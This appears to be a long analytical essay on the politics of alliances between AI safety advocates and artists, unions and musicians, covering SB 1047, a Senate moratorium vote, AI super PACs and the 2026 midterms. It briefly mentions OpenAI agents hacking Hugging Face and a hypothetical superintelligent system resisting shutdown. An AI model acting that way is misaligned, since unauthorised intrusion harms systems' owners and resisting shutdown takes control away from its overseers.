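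View counts measure only audience size, and they depend heavily on packaging. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the Berkeley gathering about a video that flopped until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title. It then drew 10 million views, though its argument was presumably no better than before. The messenger may also be unconvinced. Green, who takes a range of views on AI seriously, said he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His independence probably makes viewers trust him, but it also means many of them will hear him disagree with his sponsor.

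### Do the new people stay?

No safety group seems to have published how many of the people who first heard of it through a creator or union were still active months later. Creators have few ways to keep people involved beyond the next video. A viewer who wants to do more has to find an organization, and there may not be one nearby.

Unions are better at keeping people involved. Members pay dues, elect officers and have a contract to defend, so they have reasons to stay when AI drops out of the news. But they stay for the union, and SAG-AFTRA's leaders did not promise that members would protest against superintelligence when they signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. A safety group can expect substantial help from a union on a bill that also protects performers, but much less on an AI treaty.

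Artists are also building campaigns of their own. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes a shift from viral complaints about AI slop to organized campaigns on copyright, jobs and creative control. People who join those campaigns are potential allies, but they don't particularly need a safety group to lead them.

The hope that separate grievances will merge rests largely on the example of the climate movement. Social Change Lab, writing in Waging Nonviolence (2025), found AI protests "disparate and localized" and contrasted them with climate campaigns, which had joined scattered concerns into a global cause. Transformer adds that climate campaigners made a distant danger tangible by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. The analogy is weaker than it looks because exhaust fumes and global warming come from burning the same fuel, so campaigning for cleaner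 air also helps the climate, while artists' demands have no such side benefit for AI safety.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose a different connection, through the content of laws. Anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers, which would also help against catastrophic risks. Supporters of these laws would not need to care about extinction. The researchers admit that the effort could stall at age limits or symbolic bans. Their proposal is also a better argument for working with parents than with artists, because testing a chatbot for danger to children is more like testing for loss of control than paying artists a licensing fee is.

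Safety groups could test fairly cheaply whether people who join through other issues go on to support the groups' own demands. They could randomly assign people to receive an invitation about jobs, art or extinction, then six months later ask everyone invited to call a legislator about superintelligence. If the jobs appeal produced more calls per person invited than the extinction appeal, unions would be bringing in people who support the safety camp's own cause. If it drew more people at first but produced no more calls, the alliance would still be useful for shared bills, but safety advocates would have to recruit supporters for their central demand themselves.

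## Does the alliance add moral legitimacy or look opportunistic?

Artists and workers could help safety advocates even if they never lobbied about superintelligence. Safety advocates ask people to make sacrifices now to prevent a loss that hasn't happened, and they rely on experts whom critics accuse of serving donors or AI companies. An illustrator whose pictures went into a training set without permission can explain what went wrong without relying on a forecast. When the two campaign together, the public may extend some of its sympathy for the illustrator to the advocate, but it may also conclude that the advocate is using the illustrator.

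### The moral claims of artists and workers

Artists and workers claim a right to consent, credit, pay and a say in how companies use AI. Sean Astin, the president of SAG-AFTRA, and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its chief negotiator, raised the first three over Tilly Norwood, the AI-generated "actress". According to TheWrap, they said her makers had trained the software on performers "whose work was taken without permission, without credit and without compensation". On having a say, Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026) reports that Crabtree-Ireland told a union summit in March 2026 that collective bargaining had been the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. A say matters separately from pay because an actor who has accepted a fee for a digital scan may still want to refuse particular uses of it.

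None of this requires opposing AI. Astin and Crabtree-Ireland attacked OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 in the same remarks, but credited it for letting people make replicas of themselves and choose whether others may use them. Fox News reported that the union also supported the White House's framework for a national AI policy, while insisting that members' performances are "not raw material to be used without consent".

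Consent can also be hard to define. Gizmodo's *Hollywood’s Labor Unions Respond to Disney’s Dystopian New AI Deal* describes an agreement that lets OpenAI use more than 200 Disney characters. OpenAI had permission from Disney, which owns the characters, but that doesn't settle what either company owes the writers and artists who created them.

People already suffering losses from AI are persuasive partly because anyone can check those losses. Their motives are also obvious, since nobody has to trace a donor to see that an actor wants to keep working. But their authority is limited to the harm they have experienced. A voice actor knows what it is like to hear a cloned voice but has no special knowledge of whether a superintelligent system would resist shutdown.

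Artists can honestly contribute evidence about how AI companies behave. If a company took people's work without asking, the public has some reason to doubt that it will ask before taking larger risks on everyone's behalf. That is a fair argument for outside oversight, though it isn't evidence that extinction is more likely.

Workers don't all have the same complaint about AI. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that many American unions see reasons to back the AI industry. Hollywood is divided too. *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (AFP, 2026) describes productions that use the technology more and more openly. In *First Look* (Rushfield, 2026), the producer Kathleen Kennedy brings together Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley, and the group publishes a framework in favor of "human-controlled AI".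 A safety group that claims to stand with artists therefore has to say which artists it means.

### When is the alliance insincere?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has suggested that such alliances may be mildly dishonest. Whether he is right depends on why an advocate supports the artists' demand and what the advocate tells people about it.

Some advocates share the artists' reasons. Artists object that companies took their work without asking. Jacob Coxon charges that AI companies are gambling with people's lives, and nobody asked the public about that either. Someone who believes that powerful firms shouldn't impose losses on people without their consent can make both complaints in good faith, and would defend the artists even if doing so had no effect on the pace of AI. Such a person may have come to the artists' cause late and be open to Ng's charge of inconsistency,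 but can still be sincere.

Other advocates agree on a policy but not on the reasons for it. Suppose artists and safety researchers both want a law that makes companies disclose their training data. The artists want to learn whose work is in it, and the researchers want to learn what dangerous material it contains. Legislators often vote for the same bill for different reasons, and people don't generally call it fraud as long as each side gives its real reason when asked.

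The charge of opportunism is justified against an advocate who merely finds the grievance useful. Suppose someone thinks training on public images is perfectly fair but expects licensing fees to slow AI labs down. If they tell an audience that AI companies are stealing from artists, they are deceiving that audience. They could honestly say, "We support licensing because it would slow AI," but this would add almost no moral legitimacy, because their reason doesn't involve the wrong done to artists.

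Safety advocates' response to a licensing deal would show whether they share the artists' reasons or only want to delay AI. If performers won fair terms and then sold AI companies a lot of new training data, the artists would have much of what they asked for, but the companies could train their models on more material than before. Advocates who only wanted delay would have to oppose the deal, while those who shared the artists' reasons would be pleased for them.

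People usually have mixed motives. A safety researcher may feel some sympathy for illustrators, doubt part of their case, and also notice that they are popular. That last thought should not stop the researcher from speaking. A workable standard is for researchers to claim no more sympathy than they would if the alliance brought them no advantage.

### The Effective Altruism Forum debates AI art

Effective altruists argued publicly over a question close to this one in the spring of 2025. Their online forum had just announced a tool for making polls, in a post that ended with an AI-generated picture of a character called Bulby. Prompted by the picture, one user started a thread titled *Should EA avoid using AI art for non-research purposes?*, where people who worry a great deal about AI had to consider how much they owed to artists.

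The user who opened the debate argued that companies had scraped artists' work without consent and then used it to undercut them. The user thought the forum would lose little by avoiding AI pictures, since most were only decoration. The user also said that many people worried about AI safety wanted to ally with those worried about present harms, and that a forum full of AI art would suggest they didn't care about those harms. It would also leave people who call OpenAI reckless open to a charge of hypocrisy for showing off its products.

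One counterargument in the opening post was that a norm against AI art would reinforce the idea that effective altruists are "luddite technology haters". So either choice risked harming the movement's reputation, though with different audiences.

Commenters quickly rebutted the environmental argument. One cited a study in which generating 1,000 images used about three kilowatt-hours of electricity. At that rate, generating 10,000 images in a year would add about 0.3 percent to an average American household's electricity use.

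The argument that AI images take income from artists was also weaker than it seemed, at least for blog posts. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that without AI, a blogger would probably have used a free picture or none, so no artist lost a fee. Another commenter's wife had used AI to make 20 realistic images of land disputes and violence for a conflict mediation in Uganda, and could not have afforded an illustrator.

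Consent divided people more deeply. One commenter observed that human artists also learn from other people's work and then compete with them. Another replied that an owner may license a work for people to look at without licensing it for machines to train on, and that someone who remembers lines from a play hasn't unlawfully copied the script. A third said scale matters because a student who learns from a painter becomes one competitor, whereas a company can copy a model as often as it likes. The licensing argument is the strongest of these, but it supports only a claim to control one's work. Illustrators could still lose their jobs even if every image in the training data were licensed.

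Taste mattered more than one might expect in a movement known for calculation. Several people found AI pictures ugly or tacky. One complained that the longer you look at them, the more likely you are to find some horribly wrong detail.

Two commenters roughly represented the opposing positions on sincerity. One, a young person, said friends would find AI art on such a forum hypocritical and thought it crucial to "use this concern to get people on our side" and then promote more pressing issues. The other thought it "somewhat epistemically toxic" to give in to a populist backlash without believing its arguments. A third felt uneasy about the artists' unpaid work but disagreed with the boycotters on other grounds, and would "rather not pretend" otherwise for the sake of appearances.

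The first of these commenters recommends what Ng fears, though only as a private strategy for a forum's illustrations. But the second overstates the danger, because a group can decline to use AI art without making any claim about it. A host who eats meat can serve a vegetarian dinner without pretending to be a vegetarian. Similarly, a safety group could use photographs out of courtesy to its allies. It would become insincere only if it announced that AI art was theft while its staff believed otherwise.

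Users voted on whether the movement should avoid AI art by dragging their picture along a line from "disagree" to "agree", and a percentage beside a comment showed how strongly its writer had voted. Of the nine commenters with a percentage, five disagreed and four agreed, three of those four only mildly, at 20 or 30 percent.

Nine self-selected commenters don't represent a movement. The forum's staff, answering questions under Tremlett's *DIY debate week* (2025), described the tool more as a way to get people to "stake out their positions" than to add up preferences. The thread is better evidence about the arguments than about the movement's views. Even commenters who rejected the moral case often accepted the reputational one.

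In *Should we avoid using AI images in activism*, a forum thread from the summer of 2026, a campaigner for veganism and climate action described posting comics about a heatwave and disclosing that they were AI-generated. Readers then argued about AI instead of the climate. One reply advised separating whether AI art is wrong from whether it wins people over. A cartoonist added that in a cartoon, "how the image was made is half the message", and suggested offering a small stipend to one of the many cartoonists looking for work.

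The campaigner settled on personal photographs and free stock images, with AI for minor editing and simple poster backgrounds. That compromise probably avoids most of the hostility, but it might not satisfy an artist who objects to how companies trained the AI tools.

### Can people who use AI every day join a boycott?

Joining a boycott would require more of safety advocates than changing their illustrations, because many of them use AI systems to write code and some study the systems for a living. The research exemption in the forum debate covers studying a model but not using it to draft an email.

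How much daily AI use undermines a boycott of AI images depends on the reason for the boycott. If the objection is that companies trained their systems on other people's work without consent, it applies to text generators as well as image generators. A researcher who boycotts AI images for that reason but uses a chatbot every day will have trouble explaining the difference to a novelist. One commenter in the forum debate saw no clear distinction between AI art and AI text, and expected that avoiding AI altogether would become increasingly "hobbling".

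Joseph Chu proposed another principle in the same debate. He wanted people to boycott AI that can replace existing workers, but to exempt tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He argued that artists already supported a boycott, and that individuals could start one without waiting for governments to agree on a pause. He compared it to going vegan. His principle has the advantage of linking artists' losses to the safety camp's larger fear, since image generators compete with illustrators much as a more general AI would compete with everyone. But it seems to condemn coding assistants, which many safety researchers would be very reluctant to give up.

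*Why not just boycott LLMs?* includes a skeptical reply to the comparison between boycotting chatbots and being vegan. The skeptic notes that very few well-paid jobs are harder to get as a vegan, whereas refusing to use AI puts people at a disadvantage in many jobs. The skeptic guesses that at most 1 to 10 percent of a population would stick to a boycott, and that those who did would be worse placed to work on AI safety. Refusing to use AI is indeed a disadvantage for anyone whose job is to understand these systems.

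A boycott of one company is easier to join honestly. More than 1.2 million people had joined the QuitGPT campaign against OpenAI's chatbot by the time of *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a 2026 forum post, though some may not have canceled a subscription. The poster disclosed that their organization, OneDay Health, had received free credits from OpenAI and still used OpenAI's model in a clinical tool. Critics could call that hypocrisy, but the disclosure lets readers judge for themselves, and a health charity may have better reasons to keep a working tool than a blogger has to keep a decorative picture.

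Safety advocates who use AI daily can credibly refuse a particular company or use if they are open about the AI they do use, but not endorse a principle that their own use violates. Those who work at AI companies could hardly join a general boycott. SAG-AFTRA has mostly asked for consent and contracts, so a safety group that called for a boycott of all AI art could end up demanding more than the actors do.

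### Do artists and unions lose standing?

Some writers on the left think the alliance damages the reputations of artists and unions, rather than those of AI safety advocates. In their view, warnings of extinction are advertising, so an artist or union that repeats them is helping the companies it means to oppose. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

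The idea predates the term. Brian Merchant, the historian of the Luddites, made a similar argument about OpenAI in the Los Angeles Times. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes him as saying that a company needn't worry about scaring customers when it sells "the fearsome power that your service promises". It also cites a similar 2019 argument by the journalist Joseph Bernstein that alarm about disinformation on Facebook had made the company's advertising business look better by making its influence seem enormous.

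Coxon's resignation revived the argument. Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, developed it in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that a language model has no goals of its own. Researchers speak of its "goals" because that helps them predict its output, but stories about extinction treat these goals as real causes that can generate further goals, such as self-preservation. He also argues that the fear gives companies a reason to keep building, since each can claim that less scrupulous people will build the technology if it doesn't. The fear also attracts money, because a machine that could end humanity seems worth an enormous investment.

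Seymour accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who supported him, believe what they say. He was less generous in his immediate reaction on X, where he called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game.

Ball's October 2026 essay for the British magazine Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, is more concerned with journalism. He objects that reporters let the industry set the terms of debate because they assume the people who build AI must understand it best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk of extinction above 10 percent was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks critics should challenge the framing rather than argue over the percentage.

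This suspicion also appears outside the left. The business magazine Fortune published a version of it in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026).

The most direct reply also appeared in Jacobin, a day after Seymour's article. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) concedes that Silicon Valley has oversold its products before, and that earlier predictions of doom, from the Y2K bug to "grey goo", did not come true. But he points out that a wolf does eventually come in the story of the boy who cried wolf. He also names people and institutions that raise the alarm but don't sell AI, including academics, whistleblowers, Britain's AI Security Institute and Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England.

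Phillips makes the stronger argument about evidence. Whether a warning helps a company's sales has no bearing on whether it is true. Seymour's point about goals is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it made no practical difference to Hugging Face whether the OpenAI agents that hacked it had real goals or only behaved as if they did. But Phillips's best independent witnesses don't all support the strongest claim, about human extinction. Bailey warned about the banking system, and Phillips himself says that readers needn't find extinction plausible to take advanced AI seriously.

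The advertising theory also fits some speakers much better than others. An executive who warns of catastrophe while raising money may well profit from the warning. PauseAI asks governments to stop companies from developing the product, so its warnings are harder to explain as advertising.

For a union, though, the danger depends less on whether the theory is right than on how employers use talk of powerful AI. Mills Rodrigo notes that companies already use the technology to justify cutting labor costs, whether or not it can do the work. Alex Hanna, a sociologist who co-wrote *The AI Con*, calls AI "a cudgel against the working class" in an interview for *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* (Hayes, 2026). A negotiator who has publicly agreed that machines will soon surpass everyone may find it harder to argue that a studio still needs screenwriters.

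In *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026), Branko Marcetic says exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged people to rely on systems that aren't ready for use in war and health care. But a union that dismissed AI as useless would struggle to explain why its members needed protection. It could more defensibly argue that employers may replace people with AI even when the results are worse.

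Hanna and her co-author, the linguist Emily Bender, have their own ties to creative workers. In a post carried by NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, Bender describes talking about their book at a science fiction convention with people whose livelihoods AI threatens. Artists who want allies against AI companies can therefore choose critics who reject the extinction story.

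Yet no prominent artist or union official seems to have said publicly that working with safety advocates would damage their own side's credibility. The nearest thing is in an extract from The Verge, republished in Labor Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* (2026), where entertainment labor groups urge the public to "stay focused on what's already happening". SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America East both answered The Verge's questions about the warnings. Wanting attention for present harms is different from calling the warnings a sales pitch, and SAG-AFTRA had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes a prohibition on superintelligence, six months earlier.

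Unions may not have to settle the dispute. Nathan Robinson, who edits the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, asked on X how AI could possibly kill everyone. But the magazine's *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that, whether or not extinction is likely, private companies shouldn't have this much power over the future. An actors' union could sign a statement making that argument without giving up its doubts about superintelligence. If a member accused it of advertising for OpenAI, the union could reply that it had said OpenAI's product shouldn't exist.

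## Do such alliances win over legislators?

Unions and the entertainment industry have lobbied legislators for decades, while many AI safety groups are only a few years old. That experience helps safety advocates only if it changes how a legislator votes or whether a bill is signed. Between 2024 and 2026, the two camps were on the same side of a California bill, a Senate vote and several election campaigns. The allies' contribution is clearest in the Senate vote.

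### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or comparable damage. The bill did not address copyright, cloned voices or pay.

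SAG-AFTRA supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and more than 120 people from film and television, including Mark Hamill and Jane Fonda, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Their open letter came after the legislature had passed the bill, so it could influence only the governor. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered the largest models regardless of how people used them and overlooked smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

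Twelve days before vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA wanted for its own members. One limits contracts that let a studio replace a performer with a digital replica, and the other requires consent from a dead performer's estate to use such a replica. The comparison is a little unfair, because SB 1047 had much stronger opponents, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi. But it suggests that actors' influence with a governor over the use of their own faces and voices won't necessarily extend to catastrophic risk.

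In 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's milder bill, SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The bill drew on advice from experts Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047. That advice and the lighter requirements explain why he signed it better than Hollywood's influence does. Hollywood's support doesn't seem to have hurt SB 1047, since none of Newsom's stated objections concerned the bill's backers.

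### The Senate vote on a moratorium

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. Safety advocates opposed it because they wanted states to be free to pass laws like SB 1047. The music industry opposed it because it might have blocked enforcement of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects performers against AI imitations of their voices.

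Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had long taken the musicians' side. At the end of June she agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium that would exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. She dropped the deal about a day later, saying it could still let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. She then joined Democrats in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to do so.

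The musicians gave a Republican senator a local reason to break with her party's leaders at the decisive moment. Safety advocates would have struggled to supply one, because the risks of superintelligence aren't specific to any state. But 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected to the moratorium, and several Republican senators disliked it on states' rights grounds. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, gave Weigel (2025) a broader explanation in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*: "People want AI, but they want to be protected from abuse." The vote tally also exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium, because its supporters had given up by then and even Cruz voted to remove it. The musicians probably helped decide when and how the moratorium fell, but it might well have fallen without them.

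Blackburn's short-lived deal should worry safety advocates more than the final vote reassures them, because opponents can win over an ally who has a narrow demand by granting it. The deal offered musicians and parents an exemption but would have frozen most state laws on catastrophic risk for five years. If the wording had satisfied Blackburn, safety advocates would have lost their most useful Republican ally, and the music industry would have had little reason to keep fighting.

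The vote also did not require a formal alliance. Musicians and safety advocates could oppose the same clause separately, so neither took on much of the other's reputation. The vote did not settle the matter, however. Weigel reports that by November 2025 the ban was back under discussion and Republicans were openly split over it. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

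### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the Pro-Human AI Declaration, brought the allies together more deliberately at its all-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026. The program listed Jacob Coxon, who had announced his resignation from Anthropic a week earlier, as a speaker. According to Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, the other speakers included Senator Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon, Blackburn, and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and a leader of the National Association of Evangelicals were also scheduled to speak.

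Labor was more prominent there than in the Declaration. The speakers included Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, which had not signed the Declaration. Weingarten wanted elected officials to promise that "we are going to make safety as important as innovation". Her model was an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training and tells teachers more about how the technology works. The agreement is a real achievement that a union could win without Congress, but it does not address superintelligence.

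Another speaker, Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, told Curi that parents would not give up a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act "for a bad AI law". Each ally had its own bill, and those bills can compete in a crowded legislative session.

The organizers wanted to persuade Congress to move faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wanted AI companies to police themselves and had just told CNN that a moratorium would let China pull ahead. Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and complained of "negative forces". The House was about to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to shield households from higher electricity costs caused by data centers. Leaders had already scheduled the vote when the Assembly met, and the bill addressed a complaint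 from local campaigners, not from actors or safety researchers.

The lawmakers on the program needed little persuading. Blackburn had helped defeat the moratorium the year before, and Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. The event may have made it easier for undecided members to join them, because a Republican can point to Blackburn and a Democrat to Sanders. But attending a conference does not commit legislators to vote a particular way. Seven weeks later, a federal law on the most advanced AI had still not passed, though its supporters predicted it would.

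The Assembly did hurt its left-wing participants' standing with one audience. World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused Sanders and the "trade union bureaucracy" of joining hands with the "fascist right", because Bannon and Amy Kremer, the chair of Humans First, were on the same platform. The site belongs to a Trotskyist movement that is hostile to union leaders in general, so its criticism is weak evidence of what ordinary union members think. It does show that appearing with Bannon can be a bigger liability for a union than warning about extinction.

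### Alex Bores and the super PACs

Elections give advocates a blunter way to influence legislators. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI for the first time in 2026. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules. Its first target, chosen in November 2025, was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety.

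Bores was far from the front-runner, and Weigel judged that the attack helped him. Josh Vlasto, the network's spokesman, portrayed Bores as a tool of effective altruists. Bores replied that the industry wanted control "over the American worker, over our kids, over the environment", defending a safety law largely in the language of the wider backlash.

He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, had spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Intercept's count is slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

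Bores's defeat is poor evidence that voters dislike AI safety, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on it. It is better evidence that a spending advantage doesn't guarantee a win, since AI-related spending supporting Bores was nearly twice the spending against him. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". As the losing candidate, he has a reason to see it that way, but he may be right. Neither network's money came mainly from artists or unions, so the race was more a contest between two wings of the AI industry than a test of an alliance with labor.

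Unions were more involved in Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that also campaigns for stricter rules. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its supporters as AI company employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. This is a closer tie than a joint statement, because people who build AI are funding the same advertisements as people who fear its effects on their work.

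On October 7 the similarly named Guardrails Action sent politicians a letter warning that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations, according to Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. On the same day the super PAC announced $1.2 million of advertising against three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported: the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whose opponent was a democratic socialist. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, adds that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had recently withdrawn a $25 million donation from Leading the Future under pressure from technology workers. The withdrawn donation was about 20 times the size of the advertising campaign, and those workers deserve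 more credit for it than the teachers do.

The three networks had very different results in November:

| Network | Main supporters | What it wants | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides the states' | Lost its competitive races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
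| Public First | Anthropic and its staff | Binding rules for leading AI companies, with support in both parties | Four Democrats won; four Republicans lost and one won |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees; two unions of educators | Stricter rules, and to make AI money "politically toxic" | All five targets lost: four Republicans and Gomez |

Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, while Gage counts $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups that favor stronger rules. On either count, the groups that want regulation were not outspent. A critic who calls safety advocates a front for wealthy donors could cite these figures, although most of the money came from people in the AI industry.

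### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and commentators disagreed about how much AI had to do with it. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argued that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories at least partly to candidates who capitalized on voters' anxiety about AI. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarized the technology writer Casey Newton's intermediate view that voters were mainly punishing Republicans over prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran, but that resentment of the administration's closeness to the technology industry was another powerful theme.

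The ballot measures are the clearest evidence because voters were deciding on data centers, not on issues such as Iran. They sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. The results for candidates are harder to interpret. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews mocked her opponent, Darline Graham, as "Data Center Darline" and won. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on new data centers and unseated Governor Greg Abbott, who had also moved against them that summer. But Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

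Two contests offer limited evidence on whether voters were rejecting AI money or simply favoring Democrats. In Florida's 25th District, the networks backed unexpected parties, with Leading the Future supporting the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supporting the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, which fits a Democratic wave better than a revolt against AI money. Gomez's defeat suggests the opposite, because a national swing toward Democrats can't explain why a sitting Democrat lost to a challenger from his left. But Gomez had nearly lost to another such challenger in 2022, so the advertisements may have tipped a race in which he was already vulnerable.

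None of this depended much on artists, but labor's contribution is easier to find. Two of the four winning Democrats whom Public First backed, Pennsylvania firefighters' leader Bob Brooks and Ohio ironworker Brian Poindexter, came from the union movement. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also won a seat in Congress. Safety advocates will therefore find some members of Congress who already have ties to unions or remember Hollywood's support, though they might have won without either.

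Legislators may also act on what they believe the election meant, whether or not they are right. Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters endorsed limits on AI and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Fear of the industry's money has probably declined too. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that in races where crypto and AI super PACs could have made a difference, most of their money went to losing candidates.

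### Research on unlikely coalitions

Political scientists have studied whether legislators respond to coalitions of groups that seldom agree. Geoff Lorenz of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln collected interest groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. He then examined which bills committees took up, since most bills die in committee. Committees favored bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes, he explains in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Large coalitions did somewhat worse than small ones, other things being equal, and supporters' campaign contributions made practically no difference.

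Lorenz thinks that a committee chair treats diverse support as a sign that a bill can survive later stages, and that a diverse set of groups has contacts in more legislators' districts. He contrasts two Republican bills from 2017. The groups that opposed repealing the Affordable Care Act were much more varied than those that supported it, and the repeal failed. The tax cut's supporters were more varied than its opponents, and it passed.

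On this account, safety advocates would gain less from another teachers' or actors' union than from their first church, police association or farm group. The coalition behind the Declaration has this kind of variety. But Lorenz counted support for particular bills, and most of the Declaration's signers have endorsed only a set of principles. Lorenz also can't rule out that varied groups tend to back bills that already look likely to succeed. And a bill that gets a committee hearing is still far from becoming law.

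The pattern was stronger under divided government, when bills have to satisfy both parties. In January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president, so broad coalitions should matter more than they did in 2026.

Poorer groups may gain the most from such alliances. Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) studies advocates for low-income Americans in the years before the 1996 welfare reform. These groups made up for their lack of money by lobbying with very different partners, who contributed other resources and information. They chose partners issue by issue instead of forming one permanent bloc. In one such partnership, anti-abortion groups and liberals opposed a proposal to deny extra benefits for children born to mothers already on welfare, and in 1995 the Senate dropped it as a national requirement. The larger reform, which most advocates for the poor opposed, still became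 law.

Safety groups now have money, at least during elections, so they need allies more for credibility with people who distrust their donors than for resources. Musicians gave Blackburn something like that credibility.

Having members with ties to both parties can also lead groups to contribute more to a coalition. Heaney and Leifeld (2017) found this in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, after interviewing congressional staff and lobbyists on American health policy. They had also considered the possibility that groups would hold back for fear of angering party leaders, but the results pointed the other way. However, health lobbyists in the early 2000s worked with a less polarized Congress, and few of them had to appear alongside anyone as divisive as Bannon.

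Government agencies seem to respond differently. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined comments that groups co-signed on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions of varied organizations, but bipartisan coalitions had no such advantage. If Congress passes an AI law and leaves the details to an agency, a union's knowledge of how employers use AI may influence that agency more than the novelty of Sanders and Bannon agreeing.

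### Which doors could close?

Safety advocates need Republican support even when Democrats control Congress. On the morning after the election, Hashim expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most bills need. Trump can also veto any bill that passes. Hashim still expected a strong law in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and thought Trump might sign it after seeing how badly his advisers had misjudged the voters.

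A partisan image could make some legislators harder to win over. Associated Press' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026) reported that in September several possible Democratic presidential candidates rushed to address the dangers of AI while Trump dismissed those dangers. Four of Guardrails Alliance's five targets were Republicans. Most of the Republicans whom Public First had supported lost, so fewer of the party's remaining members owe safety advocates anything. A Republican aide who has just watched a teachers' union pay for advertisements against the aide's colleagues has a practical reason to distrust a safety group that campaigns with that union, even if the aide doesn't think anyone involved hates technology.

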